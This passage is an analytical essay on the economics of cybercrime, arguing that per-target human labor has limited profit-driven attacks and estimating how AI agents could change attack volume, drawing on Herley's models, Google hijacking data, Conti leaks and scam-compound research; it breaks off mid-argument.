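# Human labor as the limit on cyberattacks, and what changes when AI agents do the work

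## What sets the number of cyberattacks

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or misuse someone else's computers, accounts or data. Many people and firms neglect basic precautions, but few suffer serious harm in any one year. In CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026), a survey of adults in several countries, regular use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) was 53% in 2025, and 31% of respondents always installed software updates immediately. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), run yearly by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication and 19% had trained their staff in security. But only 1% reported a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and 3% reported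 any cyber crime other than phishing (sending fraudulent messages to trick people out of money or access). Among businesses that noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0.

The pattern is similar for individuals. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated 817,000 incidents of computer misuse (hacking and malicious software) against people in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, about one for every 60 people aged 16 and over. That was 23% more than a year earlier but 54% fewer than in the year to March 2017.

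The harm looks small or large depending on what one counts. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, reporting on the same survey series as CybSafe, put self-reported victimization at a record 44%. About 43% of British businesses noticed a breach or attack, mostly phishing, though DSIT warns that firms miss some breaches and that a survey of this size measures the rare, very expensive ones poorly. The puzzle is therefore narrower than it first appears, because mass attacks that take little work per target reach a large part of the population, while the kinds that take up a criminal's working day reach very few people.

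There are too few attackers for everyone to be harmed, as Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Two billion people were then online, so two million attackers, about a third as many as the world's software developers, would each face 1,000 users. Working full time, 2,000 hours a year, they could spend only two hours a year on each user. Security textbooks often assume a single attacker who keeps trying methods until something works, which forces the defender to block everything, but most people never meet such an attacker. Herley argued that attackers predictably pass people over when the expected takings are less than the cost of the attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of a customer's dog's name, which may open an occasional bank account. Finding out the names of a million customers'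 dogs, however, costs far more than the names are worth.

### The stages of an attack for money

A criminal who wants money has to choose a target, get in, work inside and cash out. Choosing a target means picking a person or firm to attack, usually without knowing from outside who will yield anything. Getting in means gaining access to an account or machine, for instance with a stolen password. Working inside means finding what the machine or network holds and reaching the parts that are worth money. Cashing out means turning access or stolen data into money the attacker can keep. Herley lists three steps because he combines getting in and working inside, but those two require different work, and software may take over one sooner than the other.

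Each stage of an attack can take human time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that before advanced AI, few of the steps ran reliably without a person, from picking the right target to moving through an unfamiliar network. The end of an attack often takes the most work. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, pointed out that few programs pay out cash, so thieves who steal millions of passwords must still recruit and manage "mules" to empty the accounts. Mules receive the stolen money and pass it on. *Human attention per target* is the minutes or hours of human work that each additional target requires.

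### Binding constraints

In an invented example, four operators (people who run attacks, whether by doing each step or by directing software that does) work a combined 160 hours a week. They have good software and a list of 500 firms it could break into. Each firm takes 20 hours of their work, so they attack eight a week. A list of 5,000 firms would not raise that number, and neither would better software that still required 20 hours per firm. A fifth operator would add two firms a week. The operators' hours are the *binding constraint*, the scarce input that limits the number of attacks even if the others are plentiful.

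If the work falls to two hours per firm, the crew has time to attack 80 firms a week. But if one attack in five succeeds and the crew's money launderer can handle only three successes a week, attacking more than 15 firms brings in no extra money. The weekly number of attacks then rises from eight to 15 and stops there, because laundering is now the limit. Most of the disagreement about AI and cybercrime is over how far limits like this one keep real criminals below the number of attacks they have time for.

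### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

Hours of human labor matter so much because some attacks need hardly any. Herley calls an attack *scalable* if its total cost rises far more slowly than the number of targets. Spam, phishing and worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) are scalable. An attack is *non-scalable* if its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, because each one needs its own work. Examples include researching an executive to write a convincing message and guessing a person's password from their posts about a football team.

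Herley (2010) argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people than attacks that take work on each target, because the cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many users it goes to. In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley explained that a spammer's rewards grow in proportion to the number of targets and costs do not, so "you attack everyone as often as possible." An attacker who spends an hour on each person reaches very few people, and has to make up for it by finding targets worth far more than average, who are rare. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at less than 2%.

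A scalable attack, such as a message sent to millions, alerts defenders and attracts competitors, and only a minority of attack types scale at all. Many frauds combine a scalable step with a labor-intensive one. Emails promising a share of a foreign fortune go out by the million, but the fraudster must then correspond at length with everyone who answers. The British figures fit this division between scalable and labor-intensive work, with 38% of businesses reporting phishing and 1% reporting ransomware, though defenses and reporting habits also affect both numbers.

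### What an agent changes

Ordinary automation repeats the same steps against every target, so it suits spam but fails at work that differs from victim to victim. An *AI agent* can do some of that varied work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. An agent consists of an AI model, which is a program that has learned from data to turn inputs into outputs, and additional software that gives the model tools and helps it through the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this software scaffolding.

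Developers measure and bill the use of a model in *tokens*, units of text about as long as a short word. An agent reads and writes text at every step, so its work on a target has a price, which belongs in the *marginal cost per target*, the attacker's cost of attacking one more:

marginal cost per target = (human hours × hourly pay) + (tokens × price per token) + fees

If an agent takes over most of the hours, the attacker spends less on human labor and more on running the agent. Each target still costs something to attack, so the attack is strictly speaking still non-scalable, but the cost per target may fall far enough to make many more targets worthwhile.

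Where the model runs also matters. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's output. A criminal can run and alter such a model on private machines, where the developer cannot supervise it.

### The claim and its rivals

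The claim to test is that the human attention each target requires has limited the number of attacks for profit, and that AI agents remove this limit. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable firms far outnumber trained attackers, because the skills take time to learn and earn good pay in lawful software jobs, and the risk of prison deters some people. They also cite the Conti ransomware group, which advertised openings for trained staff, plausibly because more staff meant more attacks. They infer that AI will do the work of the missing attackers, lower the marginal cost of an attack, and expose firms that have invested little in defense because attackers had not found them worth the trouble. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a February 2026 paper, extends the argument from the number of attacks to what each one earns. In its account, criminals have relied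 on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much, and an agent that can read through a victim's files might do the tailoring cheaply.

Murphy and Stone's reasoning has a gap. A surplus of vulnerable firms proves that the supply of such firms doesn't limit the number of attacks, but the limit could be a shortage of labor, of knowledge about which firms will pay, or of safe ways to move the money.

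Some researchers think the main limit lies outside the technical work of an attack. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argued that profitable victims look much like unprofitable ones from outside, so wasted attempts can eat up the gains. He also argued that the theft of bank passwords is limited by the supply of mules, the people who move the stolen money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers and each mule can be used only once or twice, so stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for the effects of AI in more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found some use of AI in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams, but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. They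 think a main barrier to growth is the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which police and companies try to make harder. Their evidence is the most direct available on what small criminals do with AI. It is much less informative about organized crime groups, which they left out, and it may miss crews with effective agents, who have little reason to describe them on a forum.

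Part of this disagreement goes away because cashing out may itself be limited by human labor. Recruiting mules and answering victims take hours, and if that is why cashing out is slow, agents may speed it up too. If it is slow because banks reverse transfers and mules soon become unusable, an agent that writes better emails will not help. Any estimate has to separate these two causes.

The other rival claim grants that agents make attacks cheap and holds that defenders can make them expensive again. Herley suggested small charges, which would put a cost on every attempt, and *phantom targets*, decoys that look profitable to an attacker and yield nothing. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modeled layered defenses. Let a firm have *n* defenses, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*, independently of the rest. An attempt succeeds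 only if all of them fail, so the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ ≈ N × pⁿ, when this is small.

Ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach near 0.1% against five attempts. Adding ten more of the same quality would keep it there against over 20,000 attempts. By this arithmetic, doubling the number of defenses offsets a more than 4,000-fold increase in attacks.

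The result depends on every attempt starting afresh. Lohn also models an attacker who learns, so that broken defenses stay broken, and the original ten defenses then last only about 13 attempts. To stay safe, the firm then has to detect the attacker before the last defense breaks. With 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through stays below 5%. This assumes the firm notices intruders and repairs everything they broke. In DSIT's survey, only 24% of British businesses reported controls in all five areas covered by the government's basic security scheme, so the model better describes what a careful firm could achieve than the defenses most firms have.

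All of this applies to crime for profit. States and vandals want secrets, disruption or attention, so comparing money earned with money spent cannot predict when they will stop.

### The steps of the estimate

1. Count the human hours that each stage of an attack takes.
2. Write down the condition under which a target is worth attacking.
3. Estimate what an attack earns once the money has moved.
4. Measure how many of the hours agents have removed, including in the agent-run campaigns of 2026.
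5. Calculate the change in *attack volume* (the number of targets attacked in a period, whether or not the attacks succeed) and in *targeting breadth* (how far down the scale of size and value attackers find it worthwhile to go).
6. Check the result against recorded attacks.
7. Test whether defenders, singly or through controls they share, can raise the cost again.

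## Counting the human hours in an attack

To estimate what AI agents change, an analyst first needs to know how many hours people spent on attacks before agents could do the work. Criminals don't publish their hours, so researchers have used a company's login records, leaked office chats, interviews with people who got out of scam compounds, and the prices criminals pay each other for labor. These sources provide minutes, headcounts, wages and prices, which the analyst must convert into human attention per target.

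### Sorting the labor

For any hour of work, the analyst should ask whether the attacker would have to spend it again to attack one more target. *One-time work* serves every later attack: writing malicious software, building a fake investment site, training staff. *Per-campaign work* recurs with each batch of targets, such as drafting a message and renting servers to send it from. *Per-target work* recurs with every person or firm, such as reading a victim's email or negotiating a ransom. If a crew spends *F* hours on one-time work in some period, *c* hours on each of *K* campaigns and *h* hours on each of *N* targets, then

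total hours = F + cK + hN.

Only the per-target hours, *h*, limit volume directly. A hypothetical operator who works 40 hours a week spends five on tool upkeep, five on the week's campaign, and 30 on targets that need 6.5 minutes each, enough for about 277 targets. If software took over all the upkeep and campaign work, the operator would have ten more hours for targets and could handle 369, a third more. If it instead halved the time per target, the number would double to 554.

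The figure for *h* has to be an average, because attackers drop most targets early:

h = t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + …

Here t₁ is the time spent on each target at the start, each later *t* is the time a later stage takes, and each *s* is the share of targets that reach that stage. A 20-hour stage adds only 12 minutes to the average if one target in a hundred reaches it.

### Minutes per email account

The best timing data come from Google. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied *manual hijacking*, in which a person breaks into a stranger's email account and looks for a way to make money from it. They used 14 sets of Google's logs and user reports, collected between 2011 and 2014. Manual hijacking was rare, at about nine cases a day per million active users. In their conference slides, they put the number of accounts hijacked automatically in the millions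 and the number hijacked manually in the low thousands at most.

Once logged in, a hijacker spent three minutes on average judging what the account was worth. Hijackers searched the mailbox for terms like "wire transfer" and "bank", looked through starred messages and drafts, and checked how many contacts the owner had. They then left some accounts alone and spent another 15 to 20 minutes on each promising one, most often writing to the owner's contacts with a story about a mugging abroad and a request for an emergency loan.

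Google did not publish the share of accounts that passed the three-minute check. If it was one in five, *h* is 3 + 0.2 × 17.5 = 6.5 minutes, and a hijacker can cover about 74 accounts in an eight-hour day. If every account passed, *h* is 20.5 minutes and the hijacker can cover 23. The true *h* is probably a little higher than either calculation gives, because hijackers had the right password only 75% of the time and the timing leaves out later correspondence. A plea for money takes at least two rounds of email, one for the story and one for the transfer details, which can stretch over a day or two. The time spent waiting for replies doesn't count toward *h*, because the hijacker works on other accounts in the meantime.

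The researchers also tracked five individual hijackers for a short period. All five started work at about the same time each day, took the same one-hour lunch break and did little at weekends. They followed the same schedule for processing new password lists and for dividing the day between ongoing scams and new victims. Five people are a small sample, and the researchers call the evidence circumstantial, but it fits the 2,000-hour working year that Herley assumed.

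One of Google's experiments complicates the idea that hours were the limit. Researchers typed 200 fake passwords into 200 phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20% of the decoy accounts within 30 minutes and half within seven hours. A crew with far more stolen passwords than time would leave most of them untried for days, so these crews may have been short of passwords rather than hours. Or they may have tried the freshest passwords first, before the owners noticed, and thrown away the rest. The data fit both explanations, so an analyst who finds a fast response time should check for a backlog before concluding that labor was the limit.

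### Weeks of conversation

At the other extreme is the *romance-baiting* scam, in which a stranger builds a friendship or romance online over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer.

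The work passes through set stages. Low-level staff send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have texted a wrong number, and in the first few conversations they must find out the person's job, family, hobbies and investment experience. The team then drops anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps doubting. Staff chat with the rest for weeks or months, working from scripts and playbooks. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who extract the money.

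The researchers reconstructed the staffing of one Myanmar division of about 300 people from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and figures that HR staff confirmed. About 87% of the staff sent opening messages and built trust with targets. The other 13% handled the final extraction, management, laundering and technical work. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 87% of scam labor, but it is a share of people in a single division. The share of hours is probably higher. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that traffickers force victims to work up to 15 hours a day under quotas. If low-level staff in that division worked 15 hours a day and senior staff eight, opening messages and trust-building would take up 93% of the hours.

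Nobody has timed the hours per victim, but we can make a rough estimate. Gressel and colleagues describe workers managing dozens of conversations at once. If a worker spends a 12-hour day on 30 conversations, each gets 24 minutes a day, and a victim courted for six weeks takes about 17 hours. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If one person in 50 passes the early filter, those 17 hours add an average of about 20 minutes per person contacted. The filter is good evidence that labor is scarce, because a scammer with unlimited time would have no reason to drop anyone who was still replying.

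*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that the workforce includes at least 300,000 people from 66 countries, most of them deceived about the work or the conditions. An earlier UN News article, *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality across SE Asia*, estimated that 120,000 or more people in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia may be working under force. OHCHR itself interviewed 19 victims and took the 300,000 figure from other organizations. It warns that detailed data on the workforce are hard to get because authorities often fail to screen the people they release.

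Syndicates that use forced labor still have to pay recruiters, guards, landlords and local officials, and house and feed the workers. One worker who asked to stop was told that the company had spent too much bringing him to Cambodia to let him go. Insiders nevertheless told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor was cheaper than paying for AI models to hold the conversations. About 7,000 people left compounds on the Thailand-Myanmar border in just over two weeks in February 2025, but observers cited by OHCHR say that scam centers soon fill such gaps with new recruits. The number of hours these syndicates can draw on therefore depends partly on how quickly and cheaply they can bring people in.

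### Ransomware payrolls

Ransomware groups have left the fullest records of staff and pay, but their records of time are the least useful. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, then one of the largest groups. For *Money Over Morals* (2023), Gray, Cable and colleagues read more than 168,000 of the messages, from 463 aliases, and labeled the Bitcoin addresses in them by purpose.

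In one chat a manager called mango sent the group's leader a budget for the teams under him:

| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

That is about $1,800 a month each, or roughly $11 an hour for a 160-hour month. Krebs on Security (2022), an investigative news site, similarly put most Conti salaries at $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Staff worked five days a week, and managers staggered the shifts so that someone was always available to fix technical faults or negotiate with victims. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found an HR department, physical offices and bonus payments in the same leak. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti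 Ransomware Communication Network* (2026), which reviews the research on the chats, also describes a hierarchy with defined leadership roles and specialized tasks.

Almost none of this measures per-target work. Gray and colleagues describe mango's teams as development and infrastructure, whose output serves many attacks. Only the four people who gathered public information may have worked victim by victim, and even that is a guess from their team's name. Much of the rest of the per-target work fell to *affiliates*, partners who typically break into the victim's network, run the ransomware and negotiate. They earn a share of the ransom, so their hours never appear on a payroll. In the 17 Conti payments where the researchers could see the split, the group most often kept 20% and passed on 80%. Conti also recruited its own people to break into networks, and "targeted spammers" to write to individual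 recipients, but the chats do not record how long any of them spent on a victim.

Other leaks may help with counting hours. Chats from the ransomware group Black Basta and a database from another group, LockBit, both became public in 2025. *Inside LockBit* (2025) lists the database's contents, which include a record of the ransomware prepared for each victim and the negotiation chats. Researchers could use chats like these to count messages and working time per victim, which would directly measure one per-target task, negotiation.

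If a group's records cover several months, an analyst can also estimate *h* from monthly changes in victims and hours worked. Suppose a group's victims rose from 40 in one month to 60 in the next, while the hours its staff spent on negotiation rose from 400 to 600. Each extra victim then took ten hours of negotiation, regardless of the size of the rest of the organization. The method fails if staff had idle time in the first month, as people on call at night often do.

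### Maintenance

Much cybercriminal work involves no direct contact with victims. Ben Collier, Richard Clayton, Alice Hutchings and Daniel Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge and Strathclyde, studied the people who keep shared criminal services running. They drew on interviews with operators and staff, existing case studies and forum posts, according to PortSwigger's *Life on the wild side is often tedious, repetitive*. The services included botnets (networks of infected computers that an operator controls remotely), hosting companies that ignore complaints, and sites that knock other websites offline for a fee. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), a summary on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, lists the daily tasks as keeping customers happy, avoiding the police, finding a new host after a ban and enforcing the service's own rules. Burnout, boredom and low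 pay are common.

The study establishes what kind of work this is but doesn't measure how many hours it takes. Who does the work matters for the estimate. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* points out that a criminal who rents a tool need not build or maintain one, so the skill needed falls close to zero and crime can grow in volume. The provider's maintenance hours become part of the fee the criminal pays, which falls under the fees term of the marginal cost formula. An analyst who counts the provider's hours must leave out the fee to avoid counting the same labor twice.

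Maintenance also grows with volume, though in steps. A sender of mass email may need a new host only after a ban, but bans come faster to those who send more. If each new host takes two hours of work and lasts for 10,000 messages, maintenance takes under a second per message. If hosting companies cut that to 100 messages, it takes more than a minute per message, and work that was a negligible part of the campaign now limits the number of targets.

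### The price of a few seconds

Some human attention has been sold at an open market price. A *CAPTCHA* is a puzzle, usually a picture of distorted letters, that websites use to keep software from registering accounts in bulk. Criminals get around it by paying services whose workers solve the puzzles. For *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) bought solutions from eight of these services over about five months, sending most of them more than 28,000 puzzles. They also signed up as workers at two job sites to see what the sites paid.

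Half the answers came back within 14 seconds. Customers paid $1 to $20 per thousand answers, and workers earned 50 cents to $1 per thousand. At 12 seconds each, a thousand puzzles take three hours and 20 minutes, so a worker with no gaps between puzzles earned 15 to 30 cents an hour. The hundred best earners at one site averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses.

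CAPTCHAs were meant to require a human for every registration, and they did, but the human's work cost only a tenth of a cent. Job advertisements in 2007 offered up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. Wages fell by more than 90% in three years, with no advance in software, as CAPTCHA-solving services recruited workers in Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. When human attention limits an attack, attackers can loosen that limit by finding cheaper workers.

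The same market shows that criminals don't always automate what they can. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program with 30% accuracy that cost $10,000 to write would need about 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hired labor at 50 cents per thousand puzzles. Websites changed their puzzles long before a program could make that many attempts. The owner of one solving service told the researchers he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time." An agent therefore has to be cheaper than the cheapest person who can do the task. For reading letters, that person earned 15 cents an hour, while a Conti employee cost about $11 an hour and an affiliate took most of the ransom. An estimate should keep hours at such different prices in separate rows.

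### Hours by stage

The table below sorts the work by the four stages of an attack. The minutes for email accounts are Google's measurements, and the 17 hours come from the rough calculation above. A romance scam fits the stages loosely, with winning the victim's trust taking the place of getting in.

| Stage | One-time or per-campaign work | Per target: email account | Per target: romance-baiting | Per target: ransomware |
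|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Writing scripts; buying phone numbers and identities | 3 minutes, after logging in | First few conversations; not timed | Not timed |
| Getting in | Writing malware; building phishing pages; training staff | Typing a stolen password; not timed | About 17 hours for each person who passes the filter | Mostly affiliates; not timed |
| Working inside | Maintaining servers and tools | 15–20 minutes, for promising accounts only | Senior staff persuade the victim to invest; not timed | Mostly affiliates; not timed |
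| Cashing out | Fake investment sites; laundering arrangements | Replies to contacts; not timed | Senior staff extract and launder the money; not timed | Negotiation, with staff on call day and night; not timed |

Only the email column has measured times, and they are more than ten years old. "Not timed" means unknown, so an analyst should enter a range there and see how much the result changes. The ransomware column, which matters most to firms and insurers, has no times, so any claim that an agent saves a given percentage of a ransomware crew's labor depends on an assumption about how much labor the crew used without it.

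### Counting only the hacking

A count of the human hours in an attack should include the work that takes no technical skill. In Google's data, the "hacking" was someone typing a stolen password, and all the labor the researchers timed was reading and writing email. In the scam compound, technical staff were part of the 13%.

An incomplete count of hours matters most when software speeds up one stage of an attack. Suppose a ransomware crew spends ten hours breaking into a firm and ten more reading its files and negotiating, and a new tool cuts the first ten hours to one. The crew's time per firm falls from 20 hours to 11, so it can attack 1.8 times as many firms. An analyst who had counted only the break-in would predict ten times as many. The count should also include any hours the crew spends managing the people who move stolen money.

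### Dividing the payroll by the victims

The opposite mistake is to divide everything a group spends by the number of its targets and treat the result as the cost of attacking each one. Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million in salaries and reimbursements at Conti, which attacked thousands of organizations. If the number was 2,000, Conti spent an average of $15,600 on each. That average doesn't show that Conti lost money on firms likely to pay less.

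But most of this money paid for software, servers and management that Conti needed whether it attacked 1,000 firms or 2,000. Attacking one more firm took a few hours of somebody's time and perhaps some fees, so it could be worth attacking much smaller firms. The payroll also leaves out the affiliates, whose share of a ransom was usually larger than the group's own. Dividing the payroll by the number of victims therefore includes a lot of labor that doesn't depend on the number of attacks and omits much of the labor that does. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

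How much of a payroll is fixed depends on the period. Over a month, a group can attack more victims with the managers and programmers it already has. Over several years, a group that doubles its attacks will probably hire more of both, so some of their pay belongs in the cost of an extra target. Per-target hours alone are therefore the better guide to next quarter's attacks, but a five-year forecast should also include the part of the overhead that has grown with attack volume in the past, if any leak covers enough months to show it.

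## Working out which targets are worth attacking

To predict attacks from a count of labor hours, an analyst has to compare the cost of those hours with what a target would pay. Herley modeled how attackers choose targets in his 2012 paper on Nigerian scammers. In the model, an attacker who maximizes profit still leaves many profitable victims alone, because finding them would cost too much.

### The profit condition

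In a population of *N* people or firms, *M* are viable targets, meaning that they yield a net profit if attacked, so the density of viable targets is d = M/N. Every viable target yields the same gain, *G*. Every other target yields nothing and costs the attacker *C*, the marginal cost of the attempt. The richest people in the world are easy to identify, but wealth alone does not make a target viable. A thief who gets a rich person's bank password but can't move the money irreversibly gains nothing and loses *C*.

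An attacker who goes after everyone gains *G* from each of the dN viable targets and loses *C* on each of the other (1 − d)N. That is profitable if

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failure costs for the attacker to break even. For spam, the cost of a failure, *C*, is close to zero, so almost any density of viable targets is enough. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that *C* is never exactly zero. If it were, criminals would attack every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

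*G* is net of the attacker's costs. If a success brings in *V* before costs, then G = V − C, and the condition becomes d × V > C. An analyst who starts from a gross figure, such as an average ransom, can use this second version to avoid subtracting the cost twice.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers to try it on. The researchers sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities. Human experts spent about 30 minutes researching and writing each of their emails, and 54% of the recipients clicked the link. Nobody has good data on how many clicks turn into money, so the researchers used 2.35%, the median rate at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers. They took $136 per success from an industry estimate. Multiplying the click rate by the 2.35% gives a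 density of about 1.3%.

Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn the average American wage of $34.55 an hour spends about $17 worth of time on each email and needs a density of nearly 13%, so the work loses money. At the global average wage the researchers used, $2.25 an hour, an email costs $1.14 and the required density is 0.8%, so the work is profitable. With an AI tool that needed one minute of human time per email, the required density at that wage was 0.06%. But the 2.35% is a guess. At the lowest rate the researchers considered, 0.6%, the density falls to 0.3%, and even an expert earning the global average wage loses money. The researchers also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they say probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

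### Ranking the prospects

Some prospects look better than others, so attackers can attack only the more promising ones. Herley assumes that the attacker combines everything they can see about a person, such as address, job and accounts, into one score. If that score implies a probability *P* that the person is viable, the attack is worth making when P × G > (1 − P) × C, or P > C/(G + C), where G is the gain from attacking a viable person and C is the cost of attacking someone who isn't viable. An attacker whose gain is nine times the cost should attack anyone with a better than 10% chance of being viable.

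Let *tp* be the share of viable targets that the attacker goes after, and *fp* the share of non-viable ones. The letters stand for true positives and false positives, terms from medical testing. The expected return is

E = (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C) × N.

Suppose the attacker sorts the whole population by score and works down from the top. Plotting the share of viable targets reached so far (tp) against the share of non-viable ones (fp) at each point on the list gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Both shares start at zero and rise to 100% once the attacker has reached everyone. The curve is a straight diagonal if the scores are useless, but if they are useful, viable targets are concentrated near the top of the list, so it climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

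The slope of the curve measures how good the next few names are. A slope of 11 means that going slightly further adds 11 percentage points of the viable targets for every point of the non-viable ones. Going further adds d·Δtp·G in gains and (1 − d)·Δfp·C in losses, where Δ means a small increase. The attacker should continue as long as the gains are larger, and stop where

slope = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G).

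There are still viable targets below the stopping point, but the failures it takes to find them cost more than they bring in.

### A tenfold fall in density

In Herley's main example, the attacker scores a randomly chosen viable person higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time, and the gain is nine times the cost. The table applies his percentages to an invented population of 100,000, with C = $10 and G = $90.

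| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Slope at the stopping point | 1 | 11 |
| Viable targets attacked | 8,180 (81.8%) | 340 (34%) |
| Non-viable targets attacked | 16,380 (18.2%) | about 1,290 (1.3%) |
| Share of everyone attacked | 24.6% | 1.63% |
| Net return | $572,400 | about $17,700 |

At a density of one in ten, attacking everyone would break even, so the entire $572,400 profit comes from choosing targets well. At one in 100, there are a tenth as many viable targets, but the attacker reaches only 1/24 as many of them and earns 1/32 as much. An attacker who kept the selection rule from the higher density would lose about $107,000. At either density, a person is worth attacking only if they have at least a 10% chance of being viable, and far fewer people meet that cutoff at the lower density.

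The same clues are worth less when viable targets are rarer. Suppose that some combination of job, address and employer makes a person 90% likely to be viable in a population where one in 100 is. Where one in 100,000 is viable, a person with exactly those features has a chance of about 0.9%. (Herley gives 0.09%, but he uses an approximation that holds only for small probabilities.)

The number of victims falls faster as viable targets become rarer. When a successful attack earns 100 times what each attempt costs, a drop from one viable target in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

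### Why the letter mentions Nigeria

Herley found that 51% of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune, and another 34% named a different West African country. The senders make up the story, so they could just as easily name Switzerland. Many people now associate Nigeria with scams, which makes it a poor choice for a sender who wants as many replies as possible.

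Herley argues that the senders want to limit replies, because each one means hours of correspondence. In the model, the attack begins with the reply. The senders can't see in advance who is gullible, so they use the letter to filter recipients. People who know the scam, search for it online or ask a relative delete the letter, and the few who answer are unusually likely to pay.

In an invented example, a fraudster values time at $5 an hour and spends an average of four hours on each person who replies to a letter. A plausible letter brings 2,000 replies, and 20 of these people send $1,500 each. The fraudster takes in $30,000 but spends 8,000 hours, worth $40,000, and so loses $10,000. An implausible letter brings 100 replies, and ten of these people send $1,500 each. The fraudster takes in $15,000 and spends 400 hours, worth $2,000, and so makes $13,000.

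Herley inferred this from the wording of the letters. He had no records of what senders earned or how they spent their time, and the senders may have just copied letters that had worked before. The letters would filter replies even if nobody had designed them to. Gressel and colleagues found more direct evidence that fraudsters ration their attention in the scam compounds they studied, where staff filtered targets early. Staff there also favored people who seemed lonely.

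In Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, would remove scammers' reason to filter out people who are likely to back out. Scammers could answer those people too if software handled the correspondence, and far more people would fall for a subtle approach than for a story about a king's lost fortune. The example above supports this if each conversation costs 50 cents. The plausible letter then earns $29,000 and the implausible one $14,950, so the filter that used to save the fraudster money now cuts their income by about half.

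Their argument implies that if agents have taken over the correspondence, opening messages should become more believable, because fraudsters no longer need to scare off doubters. An analyst can check for this change, but it would be weak evidence of agents on its own, because fraudsters also use AI to fix their grammar and to translate, which makes messages more believable even when people still write the replies.

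### Many small opportunities

Twenty small groups of viable targets are worth much less to an attacker than one large group with the same total. Herley splits up the population from the second column of the table, where the attacker stops at a slope of 11 and reaches 34% of viable targets. If half of them are vulnerable to one kind of attack and half to another, the density of viable targets for each kind is halved, so the stopping slope doubles to 22 and the attacker reaches 21.3%. With 20 kinds, the slope is 220 and the attacker reaches just under 2%, a seventeenth of the share in the single group. The number of vulnerable people, the cost of an attack and the gain are the same throughout.

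The split hurts the attacker because each attack now fails on many more people for every viable target. Herley gives an extreme example in which everyone is vulnerable to exactly one of 10,000 kinds of attack. An attacker with 90% judgment and a gain of 20 times the cost would profitably reach less than 1% of that population.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a separate reason for the same pattern. They write the value of an attack as

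value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the weakness.

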